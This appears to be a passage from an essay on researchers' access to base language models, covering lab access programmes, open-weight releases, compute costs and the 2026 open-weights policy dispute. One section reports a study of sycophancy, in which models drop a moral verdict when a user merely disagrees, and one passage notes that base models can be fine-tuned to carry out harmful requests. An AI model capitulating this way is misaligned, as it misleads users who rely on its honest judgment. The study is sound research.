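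To limit the danger, Bucknall and Trager suggest reserving sensitive access for trusted researchers under confidentiality agreements and having a board outside the company's research teams assess each project. janus's experience suggests that other researchers may be unable to check the work if the agreement also covers outputs.

A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* was more optimistic about security. As models become more powerful, companies will need internal systems that remain safe even if an employee is hostile, and the same protections would make outside access cheaper. The commenter thought that if only a fifth as many outsiders as employees had access, the added risk could be small. This holds only if the outsiders are about as trustworthy as the employees and protect their accounts equally well.

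Cost is another likely reason. Bucknall and Trager expect the expense of running a research service to discourage companies that get little back from it. A base model with few users would still need computing capacity and staff to maintain it. Charging researchers the full cost would partly address this problem, but it would exclude some university groups.

Misuse remains a reasonable concern even on an API, since a base model has not been trained to refuse. But a base model takes more skill to direct than a helpful-only model, which will try to carry out a harmful request. If the 2026 commenter is right that labs shared GPT-4 base more readily than helpful-only models, this difference may be the reason.

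### What closed labs offer in late 2026

OpenAI's largest new programme for academics does not make up for the loss of its public base models. The programme, announced in July 2026, gives 100,000 researchers free access to the company's most advanced models through 2027. Axios reports that each participant gets a year of roughly what a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro account provides, and can invite four collaborators. A year of Pro costs about $2,400 at list price, while the Researcher Access Program offers at most $1,000 in API credit.

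The programme is for people who use AI to study mathematics and the sciences. It does not provide the weights or training data that researchers studying AI itself have requested, and a ChatGPT subscription does not include a base model or log probabilities. The smaller API grant may well be more useful for an experiment on a language model.

Anthropic is not known to offer a Claude base model to the public. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This means old models could be made available again, but it gives researchers no right to use them. The commitment may also not cover base models that Anthropic never released. Google is not known to offer a base version of its closed Gemini models to the public either, although it does release base versions of its smaller Gemma models.

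Closed labs still share models privately, mostly post-trained ones for safety testing. Commenters on Nardo's post noted that before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had given METR, which evaluates AI systems, a version without the usual safeguards. Apollo Research, another evaluator, did not have access to a version of Anthropic's Fable model without its strict filters on AI research. One commenter said that access to unreleased models might now need government approval, which would make an informal request on Slack much less likely to succeed.

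The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than these voluntary arrangements. Companies that sign it commit to giving model evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, such as "a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Under the code, companies should also consider the security risks of such access and protect against them. The provision covers only evaluation teams, and a company could satisfy it with a helpful-only model while keeping its base model private.

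## Open-weight base models as a substitute

Researchers who cannot get a closed lab's base model can download an open-weight one from another developer and run it themselves, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommended. When Codex was shut down, the choice of open-weight base models was limited to a few research releases. Within sixteen months, it included one that came close to the best closed models of the time.

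### From LLaMA to Llama 3.1

Four releases did the most to give researchers base models they could keep. In each case the developer released the base version.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Noncommercial research, by application |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Free for research and commercial use |
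| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | 7.3 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 405 billion | Meta's own Llama licence |

Meta decided case by case which academics, officials, civil society groups and industry labs could have the first LLaMA model, according to its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). In its announcement of Llama 2, Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for the first version. Many of those people probably wanted a cheap model to adapt, not a base model in particular, but the number is far larger than any known for OpenAI's research access. Meta released Llama 2 in both pretrained and chat versions, and Microsoft (2023) offered all three sizes to Azure customers the same day.

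The French company Mistral AI went further by releasing its model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. *Mistral 7B* (2023) presents the base model as the main product and the chat version as a "quick demonstration" of how easily others could fine-tune it. The Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues used to study calibration began with a base model of this kind.

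*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) confirms that Meta released both the pre-trained and post-trained versions of its 405-billion-parameter model. The research group Epoch AI, which combines benchmark results into a single capability score, ranked the model second of 67 at its release (*Llama 3.1-405B*). For a short time, then, researchers could download the base version of a model near the frontier.

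### Who still publishes base versions

Several developers still publish large base models, but a company that releases an assistant's weights no longer necessarily releases the base version too.

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Base version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | Published |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | Published |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | None listed |
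| Arcee AI | Trinity Large (early 2026) | 398 billion | Two versions published |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | Qwen3.5, largest model | 397 billion | None known |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | Published |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | Published, with earlier checkpoints |

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has stopped listing base models with its newer releases. Its *Kimi-K2* (2025), a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a base model. *Kimi K2.5*, the collection for the early-2026 successor, lists only one model and no base version. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* describes a model that always reasons before it answers, and also mentions no base version.

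Alibaba's Qwen team publishes "pre-trained only" weights for its 9-billion-parameter model, but its page for the largest Qwen3.5 model offers post-trained weights. Unreleased base weights have already limited other developers' comparisons. Moonshot AI compared Kimi K2 Base with the older Qwen2.5-72B because Alibaba had not released the base version of Qwen3-235B. OpenAI released open weights for its gpt-oss models in 2025 but is not known to have published their base versions.

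### What a downloaded copy allows

A researcher with a copy of the weights can keep using a model after its developer stops running it. Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral 7B* lists a retirement date of 30 March 2025 for the model but still links to the base and assistant weights. Even if Mistral removed those links, it could not delete other people's copies. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* offers a repackaged copy of that base model that runs on several operating systems. A team checking an old experiment can therefore use the same parameters, although it should also use the same software settings. It should avoid compressed copies because they can give slightly different outputs.

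With the weights, researchers can also control fine-tuning. They can choose the training objective, save the model at intermediate points and keep the fine-tuned model, which customers who fine-tuned davinci-002 through OpenAI could not do.

Finally, researchers can read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They can use these to look for information that does not appear in the model's answers.

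### What it costs to use Llama 3.1 405B

The weights are free, but the hardware is not. Training all of a model's parameters takes much more memory than running it, because the computer has to store several numbers for each parameter. In the usual setup, which Lenovo describes in a guide to sizing hardware, each parameter needs 2 bytes for its value, 2 for its gradient (how it should change to reduce the error) and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps three 4-byte numbers to work out the next update. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives

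405 billion × 16 bytes = 6.48 trillion bytes,

or about 6.5 terabytes. Dividing by 80 gigabytes, the memory of a common type of data-centre graphics processor, gives 81 processors. Training also needs memory for activations, so the real number is higher. Lenovo calls its formula an extreme estimate because researchers have ways to reduce the memory, but APX AI, a site that teaches machine learning, gives a similar figure of 16 to 18 bytes per parameter.

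Running the model is much cheaper, especially with weights stored at lower precision.

| Task | Bytes per parameter | Memory for 405 billion parameters | Minimum number of 80 GB processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training all parameters | 16 | 6,480 GB | 81 |
| Running at 16 bits | 2 | 810 GB | 11 |
| Running at 8 bits | 1 | 405 GB | 6 |
| Running at 4 bits | 0.5 | 203 GB | 3 |

These figures leave out activations and other working memory. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) says the 8-bit version fits on a single server, and NVIDIA fitted a 4-bit version onto two of its larger H200 processors.

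A researcher with a small budget can fine-tune the model by training an adapter, a small set of added parameters, while leaving the original weights unchanged. The computer then needs gradients and optimiser state only for the adapter. In one example from APX AI, the adapter had 4.1 million parameters and added less than 100 megabytes. On Llama 3.1 405B, Snowflake found that an adapter reduced the memory needed on each processor from 1.4 terabytes to 825 gigabytes, of which the model's own weights take 810 gigabytes at 16 bits. Snowflake fine-tuned the model on one server by also compressing the weights and moving some data to the server's ordinary memory.

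An adapter limits how training can change the model, so the results may differ from those of full fine-tuning. Researchers who need full fine-tuning can use a smaller model. By the same formula, training every parameter of Mistral 7B takes about 117 gigabytes of memory, which fits on two processors if activations are not counted. This helps explain why so many studies use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

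### A study of sycophancy across 30 model lineages

Open base models let researchers study how a behaviour develops during training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined why models give in to users who disagree without offering new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from 30 open model lineages. Of these, 504 came from pretraining, so the study would have been impossible with finished assistants alone.

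The main test used 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote some conversations in which the assistant had already judged the action wrong and others in which it had judged it acceptable. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the researchers measured how likely the model was to change the verdict. They used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels so that base models could continue the conversation as text.

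The measure of giving in, which they call capitulation, is

P(change after disagreement) − P(change after a neutral remark),

averaged over the two starting verdicts. A model that changes its verdict 60% of the time after disagreement and 40% after a neutral remark scores 0.20. The subtraction matters because some early models change their verdicts often without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did so 46% of the time.

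That model's capitulation score then rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when Ai2 added data containing instructions. The finished base model scored 0.54. Someone who tested only the finished base model might have concluded that it learned to give in from ordinary human writing. By contrast, the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open model from a Swiss project, scored 0.10 as a base model and 0.27 after fine-tuning on example answers. Across 29 lineages, scores typically changed by 0.11, up or down, between the base model and the released assistant. Post-training therefore adjusted a tendency that most of the base models already had.

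Post-training had a larger effect on which questions made a model give in. Huang and Cai compared two assistants that different developers had made from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. In the peanut example, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant. For the larger Olmo 3 models, using the base model's activations reduced the error in predicting where the assistant would give in by a further 17% to 18%, after the researchers had accounted for how it responded without pressure.

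The study provides better evidence of where in training a change occurred than of what caused it. Developers often changed the data, training objective and learning schedule together, so instruction data may not be the only cause of the rise in Olmo 3. The questions were also all in English and allowed only two verdicts, so they leave out much of what people ask assistants for.

### Where the substitution fails

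An open base model also cannot explain a different company's assistant. As the two Llama assistants show, post-training can make assistants give in on different questions even when they share a base. A researcher who uses an open base model to study ChatGPT or Claude has neither that assistant's base model nor its post-training. An open base model may not resemble a closed one on general measures either. For example, none of the open base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested was nearly as well calibrated as GPT-4 base.

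Open base models can also fall behind quickly. Epoch AI now ranks Llama 3.1 405B 169th of 248 models. Newer open-weight assistants are much closer to the frontier. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 93.5% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a broader test of expert knowledge, it scored 43.5%, compared with 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But K3's developer, Moonshot, lists no base version of it. DeepSeek does publish a base version of V4-Pro. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the V4-Pro assistant beat every other model in DeepSeek's comparison, including Claude Opus 4.6, on three of about two dozen benchmarks. A small, old model is good enough for many studies of how training works, but researchers can't use it to study how a behaviour develops in models with abilities it lacks.

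Researchers without suitable hardware need a company to run the base model for them, and companies have little commercial reason to do so. On DeepSeek's Hugging Face page, the V4-Pro assistant had 2.97 million downloads at one count, about 260 times as many as the 11,400 for its base version. LLM Reference's *Llama 3.1 405B*, an entry in an online model catalogue, listed no provider for the model in October 2026. This is weak evidence because the catalogue may have missed some providers, but it is consistent with low demand.

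### Instruction data in base models

Many recent base models were trained on text that resembles an assistant's training data. In *Trinity Large*, the American developer Arcee AI says this is true of most base releases. Arcee had an interest in distinguishing its product from competitors', but Huang and Cai give two independent examples, Olmo 3's mid-training and Apertus's pretraining data, which included instruction-style sources.

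The label "base" doesn't always make clear whether a model has had only pre-training. A developer who wanted a clean starting point for training asked Qwen about Qwen3.5-9B-Base, because its page called the model "pre-trained only" but gave its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". If a base model has already learned from assistant-style answers, researchers who compare it with the finished assistant will underestimate how much those answers changed the model.

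Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* describes a model intended to avoid this problem. It is a checkpoint saved after 10 trillion tokens, before the developers added instruction data or began lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. Arcee released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, as Mistral did with Mistral 7B. Arcee also published the base model from the end of pretraining, after 17 trillion tokens. Researchers can compare the two, but any difference could come from the instruction data, the extra 7 trillion tokens or the lower learning rate.

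TrueBase was probably trained on some AI-written text. Arcee's partner generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the full dataset, largely by having AI rephrase existing text. The two later phases of training used only 7 trillion tokens in total, so if all the synthetic text went into the dataset, the first phase, which produced TrueBase, must have included at least a trillion tokens of it. A researcher who mainly wants to avoid text by AI assistants may do better with the first LLaMA, which Meta released less than three months after ChatGPT.

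### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, American officials were debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. They accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, feared that researchers would lose access to all Chinese models and said this would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The worry applies especially to base models because DeepSeek and Moonshot have published ones with a trillion parameters or more, while American alternatives such as Trinity Large and Llama 3.1 405B have about 400 billion.

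Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that open weights are harder to keep safe because a developer cannot withdraw them, update their safeguards or prevent misuse after release. The permanence that helps researchers repeat experiments also makes a dangerous release irreversible. A base model has no trained refusals for a developer to update, and someone could fine-tune it to carry out harmful requests, perhaps with little compute by using an adapter.

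I think the risk of misuse is a good argument against releasing some models, but a weak one for withholding a base model when the assistant's weights are already public. People who want to misuse the assistant can remove its safeguards, and the assistant is easier to direct than a base model. That risk doesn't explain very well why a company would publish only the assistant. Low demand may be part of the reason, and a base model could also help competitors build their own assistants.

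Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI joined them, but Anthropic did not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*). Nearly 200 American startups also opposed a ban on Chinese models (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). These companies have commercial reasons to want open models, but an assistant model's weights would meet most of their needs, so their support does little to ensure that developers keep publishing base models.

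The United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). China could also restrict them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI in a July speech but also called for security and control, and argues that the government has not decided how to balance these aims. Either government could cut researchers off from future releases but could not delete the copies of DeepSeek's base models that researchers already have, although a ban might make it illegal to use them.
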